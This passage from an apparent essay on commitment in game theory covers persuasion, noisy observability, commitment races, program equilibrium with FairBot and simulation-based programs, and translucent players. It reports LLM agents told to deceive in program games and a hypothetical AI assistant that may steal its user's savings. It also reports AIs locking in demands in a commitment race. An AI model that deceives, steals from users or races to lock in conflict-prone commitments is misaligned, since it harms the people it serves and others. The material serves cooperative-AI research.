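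If the prosecutor could only talk, he would call everyone guilty, and the judge would ignore him and acquit everyone. If he had to find out the truth and report it, she would convict the 30% of defendants who are guilty. Suppose instead that he can choose what to investigate but must report whatever he finds. He does best with an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and incriminates an innocent defendant with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, the evidence incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge convicts all 60, although she knows that half of them are innocent and that he designed the investigation to get convictions.

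The prosecutor can't get more than 60% of defendants convicted, because only 30 of the 100 are guilty and the judge will convict only if at least half of the people facing the same evidence are guilty. The judge gains nothing from the investigation, because she reaches 70 correct verdicts with it and would have reached the same number by acquitting everyone.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's general solution uses the fact that a rational receiver's updated beliefs must average out to her initial belief. The sender can produce any spread of beliefs that meets this condition. If v(μ) is the sender's payoff when the receiver assigns probability μ to guilt, the sender's highest achievable expected payoff is the height of the lowest concave curve that never falls below v, measured at the initial belief. For the prosecutor, v is 0 when μ is below 1/2 and 1 otherwise. The curve rises in a straight line from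 0 at μ = 0 to 1 at μ = 1/2, so its height at the initial belief of 0.3 is 0.6.

All this assumes that the prosecutor cannot hide or distort a result once he has seen it. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) relaxes this assumption. In its model, the message follows the sender's announced plan with probability ρ. Otherwise, the sender learns the truth and secretly chooses what to say. The model reduces to cheap talk when ρ = 0 and to the prosecutor's problem when ρ = 1.

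When the prosecutor is free to choose, which happens with probability 1 − ρ, she always incriminates the defendant, so at least 70(1 − ρ) innocent people out of 100 defendants will look guilty. The judge convicts only if no more than 30 innocent people look guilty. If ρ is at least 4/7, the prosecutor can therefore still get 60% of defendants convicted by announcing a plan that incriminates fewer innocent people. If ρ is lower, the judge convicts nobody.

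In the laboratory, senders who could lie revealed more when their plan was binding than when they could revise it, as the theory predicts, and receivers paid more attention to the plan as ρ rose. Senders who could withhold the truth but not lie revealed less as commitment increased, also as predicted. But senders who could lie revealed more than predicted when commitment was low, as Cai and Wang's students did, and less than predicted when it was high. Fréchette and colleagues traced much of this discrepancy to a group of senders who behaved as if they could not commit even when they could.

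### What the follower has to see

Ann's 3.5 depends on Bob choosing Right when he is indifferent. If he chooses Left, she gets 1.5. She can give him a reason to choose Right by raising p to 0.51, which lowers her payoff only to 3.49. But if Bob then chose Left by mistake, he would lose 0.02 and she would lose 2. At p = 0.75 she gets 3.25, and Bob would lose 0.5 by making the same mistake.

When a leader's best commitment is a mixture, the leader's payoff typically depends on how the follower chooses between equally good replies. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) proves that if both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 the leader has a single best commitment. If that commitment is a definite action, the follower has only one best reply, but if it is a mixture, the follower has another best reply that is worse for the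 leader.

Bob also has to learn the mixture. Suppose he watches nine draws from it and replies to whichever row came up more often. With p = 0.51, he sees mostly Top about 48% of the time, and Ann averages 2.54, less than she would get by always choosing Bottom. She does better with p = 0.8, which gives her 3.16. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) contains an example in which commitment loses all its value because the number of observations is limited.

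Even a commitment to a definite action can fail if the follower doesn't see it perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that the slightest noise eliminates the leader's advantage. Suppose Bob gets a report of Ann's row that is right 99% of the time. If there were an equilibrium in which Ann always chose Bottom, Bob would expect this and dismiss a report of Top as an error. He would choose Right whatever the report, but then Ann could choose Top and get 4, so this can't be an equilibrium. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomises is Top and Left, as if Ann had moved in secret. The same argument works if the report is wrong one time in a million.

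It relies on Bob being certain what Ann will do. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that there is also a mixed equilibrium close to the original one. If reports are wrong with probability ε, Ann chooses Bottom with probability 1 − ε in this equilibrium. A report of Top is equally likely to be true or false, so Bob is indifferent between his columns after hearing it. He chooses Right with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε) after a report of Top and always after a report of Bottom, which makes Ann indifferent between her rows. Her expected payoff is 2.99 at ε = 0.01 and 2.88 at ε = 0.1.

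*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extended the point to games with more players. For almost all payoffs, at least one outcome of the game without noise has a close counterpart when the noise is small.

With slight noise, therefore, Ann can still keep her advantage but is no longer guaranteed to. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of equilibrium selection picks the equilibrium in which she keeps it. But Oechssler and Schlag (2001) examined a wide variety of learning and evolutionary processes and found that almost all of them allowed the equilibrium in which she loses it.

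Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the question on students in Berlin. Their game gives the leader 1.6 times Ann's payoffs, and the follower has the same best replies as Bob. The students never met the same partner twice. The table shows how many leaders chose the equivalent of Bottom:

| Chance of a wrong report | Rounds | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
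| None | 5 | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 5 | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% | 5 | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10% | 10 | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

With 10% noise, most leaders began by choosing Top, as Bagwell's argument suggests, but they moved toward Bottom with experience. Followers mostly treated the reports as accurate. In the noisy games, they received a report of Bottom 212 times and replied with Left only 16 times, which gave leaders who noticed it good reason to choose Bottom. The experiment is strong evidence that these students were not playing Bagwell's equilibrium, but weaker evidence that they were playing the mixed one. Followers' replies to a report of Top distinguish the mixed equilibrium, and few followers received that report in the later rounds.

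### Promises to pay

A player can also gain by committing to pay the other player. Suppose Ann and Bob play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and only Ann can make binding promises. She promises to pay Bob 1.1 if he cooperates. She still defects, but Bob now gets 1.1 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so he cooperates and she gets 3.9. She can get almost 4 by promising only slightly more than 1. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) studies a leader who can commit both to a strategy and to payments like these.

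If both players can make promises, they might seem able to escape the dilemma. Suppose each promises to pay the other 2.5 for cooperating, and both see the promises before they act. Cooperating is then dominant, and when both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each player gets 3.

But Ann can gain by making a different promise. She offers Bob 1.1 if he cooperates, and promises to return his 2.5 if she cooperates. The refund makes defecting dominant for her again. Bob can see this, so he cooperates to get the 1.1, and Ann defects and gets 3.9.

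Ann can do this whatever Bob promises, by committing to return any payment he offers. Bob can do the same to her. In an equilibrium where both make definite promises, each must get at least 4, or one of them could gain by switching to such a scheme. That would take 8 in total, but they can get at most 6 between them, so no such equilibrium exists. Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed more generally in 2005 that when each player makes binding promises alone, the outcome may be inefficient even if promising costs nothing and everyone knows the whole game. A contract that takes effect only when both sign would avoid the problem here, because Ann could not rewrite her half and still hold Bob to his.

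### Incompatible demands

In Chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. With the original payoffs, the first driver gets 5 and the second 1. Suppose both drivers can do this, and each must decide without seeing the other's choice. If both throw away their wheels, they crash and get 0. If neither does, they can toss a coin as before and expect 3 each. These are the payoffs of Chicken again, with throwing away the wheel in place of going straight, so the drivers have only moved their conflict earlier. In the mixed equilibrium, they still crash 4/9 of the time and expect only 5/3 each, so both would be better off if neither could throw away the wheel.

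Thomas Schelling made commitment central to the theory of bargaining in a 1956 essay. In one of his examples, a house buyer bets a third party a large sum that he will not pay more than a certain price. The seller can then accept that price or lose the sale. Schelling stressed that such a commitment has to be irreversible and that the other side has to learn of it. The seller could make a similar bet about the lowest price she will accept, and if both do so before they meet, they may be unable to trade even though both would have gained.

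Vincent Crawford showed in 1982 that even rational bargainers may not avoid this outcome. In his model, both sides can try to commit to a demand, and each learns only afterwards how much it would lose by backing down. Each may reasonably gamble that the other will give way, and sometimes neither does.

Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen developed this idea in 2008. Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing 100, and each can pay a small cost to try to commit to a demand. Each attempt succeeds with probability q. Suppose both try to commit to demanding all 100. If both succeed, they get nothing. If only one succeeds, that player gets 100, and if neither does, they split it equally.

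When q is 1 and Ann is sure to demand everything, Bob gets nothing whatever he does, so he saves the cost of committing and gives way. If q is 0.9, Ann's attempt fails 10% of the time, and Bob then gets 100 if he has committed and 50 if he hasn't. Trying to commit raises his expected payoff by 0.1 × 0.9 × 50 = 4.5, so he tries as long as it costs less than that. Ann reasons in the same way, so both try. Both succeed 81% of the time, and each expects 9.5, minus the cost, instead of the 50 they would get if neither could commit. Ellingsen and Miettinen proved that for small costs and any q below 1, both trying is the only outcome that survives the repeated removal of strictly dominated strategies. Common belief in rationality is enough to produce this outcome, even if the players don't hold correct beliefs about each other.

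The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches ways to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, describes a similar danger in its research agenda. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either learns of the other's.

Whether an AI should take that risk depends on how likely it thinks the other is to lock in a demand. Suppose each AI can lock in a demand for 60% of the resource. They split it equally if neither does, and get nothing if both do. If the other locks in with probability x, locking in is worth 60(1 − x) and holding back is worth 40x + 50(1 − x), so locking in is better only if x is below 1/5. With demands for 90%, the threshold rises to 4/5. Larger demands are harder to deter because an AI that gives way to one is left with so little. In the mixed equilibrium,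 both AIs lock in 4% of the time when they can demand 60%, and 64% of the time when they can demand 90%.

An AI that sees the other's demand for 60% before making its own commitment will settle for 40%, since it would otherwise get nothing. Each AI therefore has a reason to commit first, perhaps even before checking whether the other already has. This is called a *commitment race*. The Center on Long-Term Risk hopes that AIs will instead make their commitments conditional on each other's, or agree in advance on a less harmful way to settle a failed negotiation.

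The theorem about leaders applies to any two-player game once we know who commits first and that the other player sees the commitment. We can't work out either fact from the payoffs. With the same resource at stake, the same two AIs get 60 and 40 if one commits in time for the other to see, 50 each if neither can commit, and nothing if each wrongly expects the other to hold back.

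## What becomes possible when players can read each other's programs?

A commitment to cooperate only if the other player cooperates is hard to state without circularity. If Ann and Bob both commit to copying the other's action, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with their commitments. If Ann commits to copying Bob and Bob commits to doing the opposite of Ann, no outcome is consistent with both commitments. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, so that no pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements.

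The circularity disappears if each commitment depends on the other player's commitment instead of on the resulting action. Each shop's advertisement would then have to set a definite price for every advertisement the other might print. Computer programs are well suited to this because one program can read another's text as data.

In a *program game*, each player submits a program without knowing what the others will submit. Each program receives the text of the other programs and outputs an action, and the players get the payoffs for those actions. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, so no player can gain by submitting a different program. McAfee and Howard described programs of this kind in the 1980s, and Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) developed the general theory.

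### Cooperating with a copy

Suppose Ann and Bob both submit this program for the Prisoner's Dilemma: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If Ann submits anything else, the texts differ and Bob's program defects. She then gets 1 if her program defects and 0 if it cooperates. The same holds for Bob, so neither can gain by switching, and the two programs are in equilibrium.

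Defection is no longer dominant, because Bob's action now depends on which program Ann submits. The dispute about near-copies doesn't arise, because Ann's choice of program causes Bob's program to cooperate or defect. Even someone who would take the thousand dollars in Newcomb's problem should therefore submit the matching program if they expect Bob to submit it too. The proof assumes that the submitted programs choose the actions and that neither player can replace their program after the other has read it.

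### How much can players achieve this way?

The same method works in any game. The players' common program lists an agreed strategy for each of them and a punishment for anyone who submits a different text. Tennenholtz proved that a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when the players can reach it by choosing their actions independently, possibly at random, and each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others can force on it. With two players, this minimum is the player's security level, the payoff it can guarantee itself by submitting a program that ignores the other player's program.

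In the version of Chicken where mutual swerving gives each driver 6, the best mediator could give each driver only 5.25. If each driver instead submits a program that swerves when the other program is identical and goes straight otherwise, both swerve and get 6. Neither driver gains by submitting a different program, because that driver would get at most 2.

The theorem covers lopsided outcomes too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Ann and Bob might both submit a program that makes Bob always cooperate and Ann cooperate only a third of the time. Ann gets 4.33 on average and Bob gets 1. Bob can't gain by submitting a different program, since Ann's program would then defect and he would get at most 1.

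Independent choices can leave both players badly off. In a game that Kalai and colleagues use, each player can fight or yield:

| | Other fights | Other yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Yield** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

If each player fights independently with probability p, each player's expected payoff is 2p² + 10p(1 − p) = 10p − 8p². The maximum is 3.125, at p = 5/8. Tossing a coin to decide who fights would give each player an expected payoff of 5, but that requires a shared random outcome, which two programs that randomise separately don't have.

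Kalai and colleagues solved this by having the players randomise when they choose their commitments. Each player submits the name of a contract, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both name the same contract, a fixed rule adds the two numbers and uses the fractional part of the sum to choose the actions. In the fighting game, Ann might fight and Bob yield if the result is below 1/2, while Bob fights and Ann yields otherwise. As long as one player's number is random, the result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the other player can't shift the odds. If the contracts differ, both players take their fallback action, which is to fight, so a player who names another contract gets at most 2.

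With two players, such commitments can produce any payoffs that a shared lottery over outcomes could, provided each player gets at least its security level. The commitments are voluntary, because a player can always choose to play the original game.

These theorems assume that the players know one another's payoffs and have no private information, but commitments can also convey information. In another example from Kalai and colleagues, a treasure is equally likely to be at Ann's home, at Bob's home or at a third place. Each knows only whether it is at their own home, and both are needed to dig it up. If they can't communicate, they find it at most two-thirds of the time. Now suppose each can commit to being "stubborn", which means staying at home, or "flexible", which means going to a stubborn partner's home or meeting a flexible partner at the third place. If each is stubborn only when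 the treasure is at their own home, they always find it.

*A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the result to players with private information, provided that they commit after learning it and that the payoffs give them no reason to misrepresent it. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* adds commitments to disclose private information only if the other player makes a suitable commitment, and gives conditions under which the players can then reach efficient outcomes.

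### A mediator that acts for the players

A mediator can bring about cooperation even in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma if it can act for the players instead of only recommending actions. For example, each player could have the option to delegate its choice to a mediator whose published rule is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone.

If Bob delegates, Ann gets 3 by delegating and at most 1 by acting for herself. If Bob acts for himself, delegating is the same as defecting, which is her best choice. Delegating is therefore never worse for Ann than acting for herself. Both players defecting without the mediator is still an equilibrium, because neither player gains by delegating alone.

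Dov Monderer and Tennenholtz studied such mediators in games with many players. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues report in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that the two showed how cooperation can withstand players who deviate together as well as those who deviate alone.

### Why exact matching is brittle

Ann and Bob might both submit the matching program and still defect against each other, because a few extra spaces in one text are enough to make the comparison fail (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013, *Program equilibrium*). Howard wrote his program in BASIC and McAfee wrote his in the notation of mathematical logic, so the two programs would have defected against each other even though they expressed the same idea. LaVictoire and colleagues compare a population of such programs to warring cliques.

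A program could carry a list of other program texts it will accept, but its author would have to foresee every one. Comparing what the programs do would be better, but no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs always behave alike. However, a program only needs to determine whether the other will cooperate with it, which it can sometimes do by finding a proof or running a simulation.

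### Cooperating when there is a proof

*FairBot*, the simplest program of the first kind, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. It might seem that both could search for ever, or give up and defect. Vladimir Slepnev showed in 2012 that they cooperate, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. *Löb's theorem* states that if a system of arithmetic can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can prove P itself. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. The argument then runs as follows:

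1. Suppose P has a proof. Each program would find a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate and P would be true. The system can establish this by examining the two programs, so it can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true".
2. Construct a sentence S that means "if S has a proof, then P is true". Kurt Gödel showed how to write sentences that refer to themselves in this way.
3. Suppose S has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that S has one. Putting this together with S gives a proof of P. By step 1, P is then true.
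4. Step 3 has shown that if S has a proof, P is true. This is exactly what S means, so S is now proved.
5. Since S has a proof, P has one too, as in step 3. Both programs find it and cooperate.

Steps 2 to 5 prove Löb's theorem and work for any statement that satisfies step 1. Most statements don't, because a system of arithmetic can't generally prove that its own proofs are reliable. P satisfies it because the two programs act on whatever proof they find.

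Two FairBots are also in equilibrium. A player who submits a different program gets at most 3 if that program cooperates. If it defects, FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and defects too, so the player gets 1. The two FairBots don't need identical text or even the same programming language.

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that can search only for proofs up to a fixed length. A program that searches proofs of up to ten characters can't prove even that an unconditional defector will defect, but one that searches up to a billion characters can. With a high enough limit, a version of Löb's theorem still applies and two FairBots cooperate.

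The same logic can produce defection between programs that look more trusting. Suppose each program cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. If there were a proof that both defect, both would find it and defect, which is step 1 with "defect" in place of "cooperate". The rest of the argument follows, so with a high enough limit these two programs defect against each other, even though programs that demand a proof of cooperation end up cooperating.

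FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 3 when it could get 5 by defecting. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore proposed *PrudentBot*, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that always cooperate.

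PrudentBot's second proof needs a slightly stronger system. FairBot defects against an unconditional defector because there is no proof that the defector will cooperate. Proving that no such proof exists requires assuming that the system is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot adds that assumption as an extra axiom.

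In practice, the main difficulty is finding the proofs. Critch and colleagues' programs check every possible string in alphabetical order. Real proof software searches more efficiently, but proving anything useful about a large neural network may still be impossible.

### Cooperating with a simulation

A program could instead run the other program and copy what it does. But if both do this, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on forever. The program in *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this by cooperating immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result.

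When two of these programs play each other, each new simulation has probability ε of ending the chain. With ε = 0.1, the chain lasts ten runs on average. The last run cooperates, the run before it copies that move, and so on back to the first run, so both programs always cooperate.

Suppose Ann submits an unconditional defector. Bob's program cooperates with probability ε and otherwise copies her defection, so she expects

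5ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε.

This is less than 3 if ε is below 1/2. But Ann could also submit a program that defects only some of the time. If it defects with probability d, Bob's program defects only if it runs a simulation and sees a defection, which has probability (1 − ε)d. The simulated run and the real one use separate random numbers, so the two actions are independent and Ann expects

3 + (3ε − 1)d − (1 − ε)d².

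When d is small, the last term is negligible, so Ann can gain if ε is above 1/3. At ε = 0.4, for example, always defecting yields only 2.6, but defecting one time in six yields 3.017. If ε is 1/3 or less, no value of d gives her more than 3. This analysis covers every program Ann could submit that halts and uses its own random numbers. Such a program can't distinguish a simulation from the real game, so against Bob's program it defects with the same probability d in both.

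The calculation matches the one for tit-for-tat in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that ends after each round with probability ε. Each simulation in the program game corresponds to an earlier round of the repeated game. The repeated game lasts 1/ε rounds on average. Always defecting against tit-for-tat yields 5 once and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 4 + 1/ε, or 1 + 4ε when divided by the expected number of rounds. A player who defects once and then cooperates gains 2 immediately and loses 3 in the next round, if there is one. This is unprofitable if 2 ≤ 3(1 − ε), so ε must again be at most 1/3.

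### Simulation with three players

With three players, each program has to simulate the other two, and each of those simulations runs two more. Every simulation leads to 2(1 − ε) new ones on average, so when ε is below 1/2, the number of simulations tends to grow and the programs may never finish.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program finds the first number below ε, and that number's position in the list determines how many earlier rounds to simulate. The program gives the simulated programs the same list with some entries removed from the start, so they simulate fewer rounds and the process must end. The number of simulations can still be enormous, but most are duplicates, so storing the results keeps the expected running time finite.

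Programs like these can respond to a whole imagined history instead of a single move. Cooper and colleagues proved that they can reach any payoffs that a shared lottery could produce, as long as each player gets strictly more than the lowest payoff the others can force on it.

If each program has its own random numbers, some of these outcomes can't be achieved. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates can split 30 pieces of gold equally. A pirate who runs off while the others cooperate gets 14 and leaves them with nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, each pirate gets 9 whatever the third does, but one lawyer can't stop a pirate who runs off.

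Suppose the first pirate's program runs off with probability 3/4, and uses its random numbers in such a way that it does the same thing in every round that another program simulates. The other two programs run separate simulations, so each detects the theft with probability 3/4, independently of the other. If they respond by hiring lawyers, both do so only 9/16 of the time. The first pirate then expects

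(9/16) × 9 + (7/16) × (¾ × 14 + ¼ × 10) = 10.75,

which is more than the 10 he gets by cooperating. If the others respond by running off too, he still expects 10.66. With a shared list, both programs would see the same theft and hire lawyers together.

Cooper and colleagues also proved that without shared random numbers, no simulation-based programs of the general kind they studied can reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's matching programs can. Exactly which outcomes they can reach is an open question. The pirates' problem doesn't arise in games where each player's payoff is the sum of separate effects of each player's action. In these games, private random numbers are enough to reach any outcome that independent choices can produce and that gives each player strictly more than the payoff the others can hold it to.

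### Which program should a player submit?

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium in the program game. If both players submit programs that always defect, neither can gain by switching, because no program gets a payoff above 1 against an unconditional defector. The theorems show that transparent players can cooperate, but they don't guarantee that strategic players will.

No program does best against all others. For any program that Ann might submit, Bob could have submitted one that defects against that exact text and cooperates with every other program. Whether she should choose a FairBot, a simulator or a defector therefore depends on what she expects Bob to submit. FairBot can cooperate with many programs that its author has never seen, but only if it can prove that they will cooperate with it.

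Talking beforehand can help players choose matching programs. Kalai and colleagues compare them to a buyer and a seller choosing among countless contracts in an estate agent's office, where nothing happens unless both sign the same one. Without talking, they would probably fail to pick the same contract, but they can easily agree on one if they talk. Unlike a promise to cooperate in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise to submit a particular matching program is self-committing. If Bob believes Ann, she has an incentive to keep her word, because his copy of the program will defect against any other program.

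Reading each other's programs lets the players enforce an agreement, but they may disagree about which program to use. Ann would prefer the program that gives her 4.33 and Bob 1 to the one that gives them 3 each, and Bob would prefer the reverse. If each submits a different one, both programs defect.

Programmers have also found it hard to write programs that make good use of another program's code. In a 2013 open tournament where programs could read each other's code, the three most successful programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random, as Glass (2026) recounts in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*.

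### Language models that write programs

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked whether language models could do better. To test first whether models could understand strategies written by people, they gave twelve models the code for 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and still 84% of the time when meaningless strings replaced all the names in the code. Prompting models to reason step by step greatly improved accuracy, for example from 40% to 80% for Mistral Small.

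This skill is useful in a program game, but a player has to answer a harder question. Tit-for-tat and an unconditional cooperator both cooperate in this test, although a player could exploit only the unconditional cooperator.

In the main experiment, pairs of agents based on Kimi K2, an open-weight model, played matches of ten stages. At each stage, the two agents submitted Python programs that could read each other's code and then played ten rounds of a game. Before writing its next program, an agent could see its opponent's last one and the results so far. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times.

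One of the two games was the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. The agents' programs used the opponent's code most at the first stage and much less later. They also became simpler, as the agents settled on variants of tit-for-tat that responded to the opponent's moves. The other game was the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and a player loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of their colour. Here the programs grew more complex over most of the match. One of them simulated the opponent's next move, though it used a simple greedy rule instead of running the opponent's program.

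Agents with cooperative instructions lost only a few points to the others. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to calculate which kind of agent would spread in a population where more successful kinds become more common. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over from any starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

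The experiment is good evidence that this language model could, to some extent, both write and interpret such programs, which the theorem could not have shown. It is much weaker evidence about cooperation through transparency, because the programs met for ten rounds at a time and could reward and punish each other without reading any code, as they increasingly did. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the stable populations as approximate program equilibria, but a program equilibrium requires that no program of any kind can do better, and they tested the three kinds of agent only against one another and their own kind.

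### Strategies written in ordinary language

Glass replaced the programs with short documents in English. In each encounter, one player decides whether to split 60 units equally or take them all. Each player's document explains how that player would decide after reading the other's. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reads both documents and determines which choice the deciding player's document implies. The payoff from receiving v units is ln(1 + v), so each extra unit is worth less than the one before.

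Each player in a pair plays both roles, so the total payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 6.87 if both share and 4.11 if both take. If only one shares, that player gets 3.43 and the other gets 7.55.

Glass ran a tournament between nine strategies. Mirror, which shares with anyone who would share with it, won. The strategy that always shares came second to last, and the one that always takes came last. If all nine players always took, that would still be an equilibrium, just as mutual defection is in the program game.

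When two Mirrors meet, their documents are consistent with both sharing or both taking. FairBot resolves this ambiguity with Löb's theorem, and Oesterheld's program resolves it by sometimes cooperating without looking at the other player's program. Here Claude, the adjudicator, decided that both share. Glass attributes this choice to the adjudicator because the documents don't require it, and another adjudicator could have decided that both take.

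Other models mostly interpreted the documents the same way Claude Opus 4.6 did. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with it on 79 of the 81 decisions, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed on 78. The disagreements were all about finer points, such as whether a strategy counted as helping defectors. This suggests that plain-language strategies can avoid the brittleness of exact matching, at least with these nine documents.

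The tournament also shows how conditional cooperators can conflict. One strategy, Cooperation Coalition, takes from players who share with everyone, because their generosity rewards defectors. Another, Chivalry, takes from anyone who would take from such a player. Both share with copies of themselves and with Mirror, but they take from each other. Glass simulated populations in which successful strategies spread quickly. Starting from about 80% of the initial mixtures, Cooperation Coalition survived and Chivalry nearly vanished, and the reverse happened in the other 20%.

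## What if players see each other only in part?

FairBot and similar programs need the full text of the other player's program. In practice, the owner of an AI system might let others test it without showing them how it works, or share only some of the code. Cooperation is still possible with partial access, but only if what one player sees depends on what the other is going to do.

### Intentions that may leak

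Suppose Ann and Bob both intend to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If Ann switches to defecting, Bob finds out in time with probability q and then defects too. Switching gives her an expected payoff of 5(1 − q) + q = 5 − 4q, and cooperating gives her 3, so cooperating is at least as good when q is 1/2 or more.

Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, call players *translucent* if a change in their plans may show. They describe two firms, each deciding whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward r and imposes a large penalty p on the other firm. Each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and a decision to sue leaks with probability ε, in which case the other firm sues too. If a firm expects the other not to sue unless there is a leak, it should not sue either when pε is greater than r. With a penalty of 100 and a reward of 2, a 3% chance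 of a leak is enough.

Ann may also doubt that Bob intends to cooperate. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) considers a player who thinks the other will cooperate with probability β and will detect a planned defection with probability α. With the usual payoffs, the expected payoff is 3β from cooperating and 1 + 4β(1 − α) from defecting, so cooperating is at least as good when α is at least (1 + β)/(4β). If β is 1/2, α must be at least 3/4. If β is below 1/3, defecting is better even when detection is certain.

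Capraro and Halpern used this idea to explain why people cooperate in anonymous one-shot experiments. Strangers at computers can't detect each other's intentions, but they may bring expectations from everyday life, where people often reveal theirs. As support, Capraro and Halpern cite evidence that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies. If participants in these experiments believe others can detect their intentions, they are mistaken and would earn more by defecting.

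Halpern and Pass also asked what players might do if they could hold any beliefs about leaks, as long as each player is rational, believes the others would stay rational even if it changed its own plan, and so on. These assumptions rule out an action only if its highest possible payoff is below the lowest possible payoff of some alternative. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating can yield 3 and defecting can yield as little as 1, so cooperating is not ruled out, and neither is defecting.

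Cooperation here requires both players to be translucent. If only Ann's plans could leak, Bob would defect whatever he learned, so Ann would have no reason to cooperate. One-sided access is more useful in games where the player who sees the other's plans wants to reward cooperation.

### Paying to simulate the other player

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, give an example of such a game. Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering an AI assistant from a company called Bobble to manage them. Bobble can instruct the AI to cooperate or to steal the money. The payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first:

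| | AI cooperates | AI steals |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Walk out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In every equilibrium, Bobble is likely to choose theft and Alice walks out. Now suppose Bobble shares enough code for Alice to simulate the AI and find out what it will do. Running the simulation lowers her payoff by 7. Alice still can't always trust Bobble, because if Bobble always cooperated, she would skip the simulation and trust it anyway, and Bobble would then do better by stealing.

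In one equilibrium, both players randomise. Bobble steals 7% of the time, so trusting him blindly costs Alice 0.07 × 100 = 7 on average, the same as the cost of a simulation. She simulates 5/6 of the time and trusts blindly otherwise, so theft gives Bobble 150/6 = 25 on average, the same as cooperation. Alice expects 0.93 × 25 − 7 = 16.25 and Bobble expects 25, so both are better off than if she walked out.

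If a simulation costs c, Bobble steals c% of the time and Alice's expected payoff is 25 − 1.25c, which falls to zero at c = 20. She still simulates 5/6 of the time, because that fraction depends only on Bobble's payoffs. Lowering the cost therefore makes Bobble steal less often, even though Alice doesn't simulate more often.

The original outcome also remains an equilibrium. If Bobble steals at least 72% of the time, a simulation isn't worth 7 to Alice, so she walks out. Bobble then loses nothing by planning to steal.

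Kovařík and colleagues proved a similar result for all games in which one player can simulate the other and the only obstacle to cooperation is that the first player can't trust the second. In these games, both players would do better than in any equilibrium if the second player could commit to a definite action. Except in games with certain ties between payoffs, allowing simulation adds an equilibrium that is better for both players than every equilibrium of the original game, as long as simulating reduces the first player's payoff by a small enough amount.

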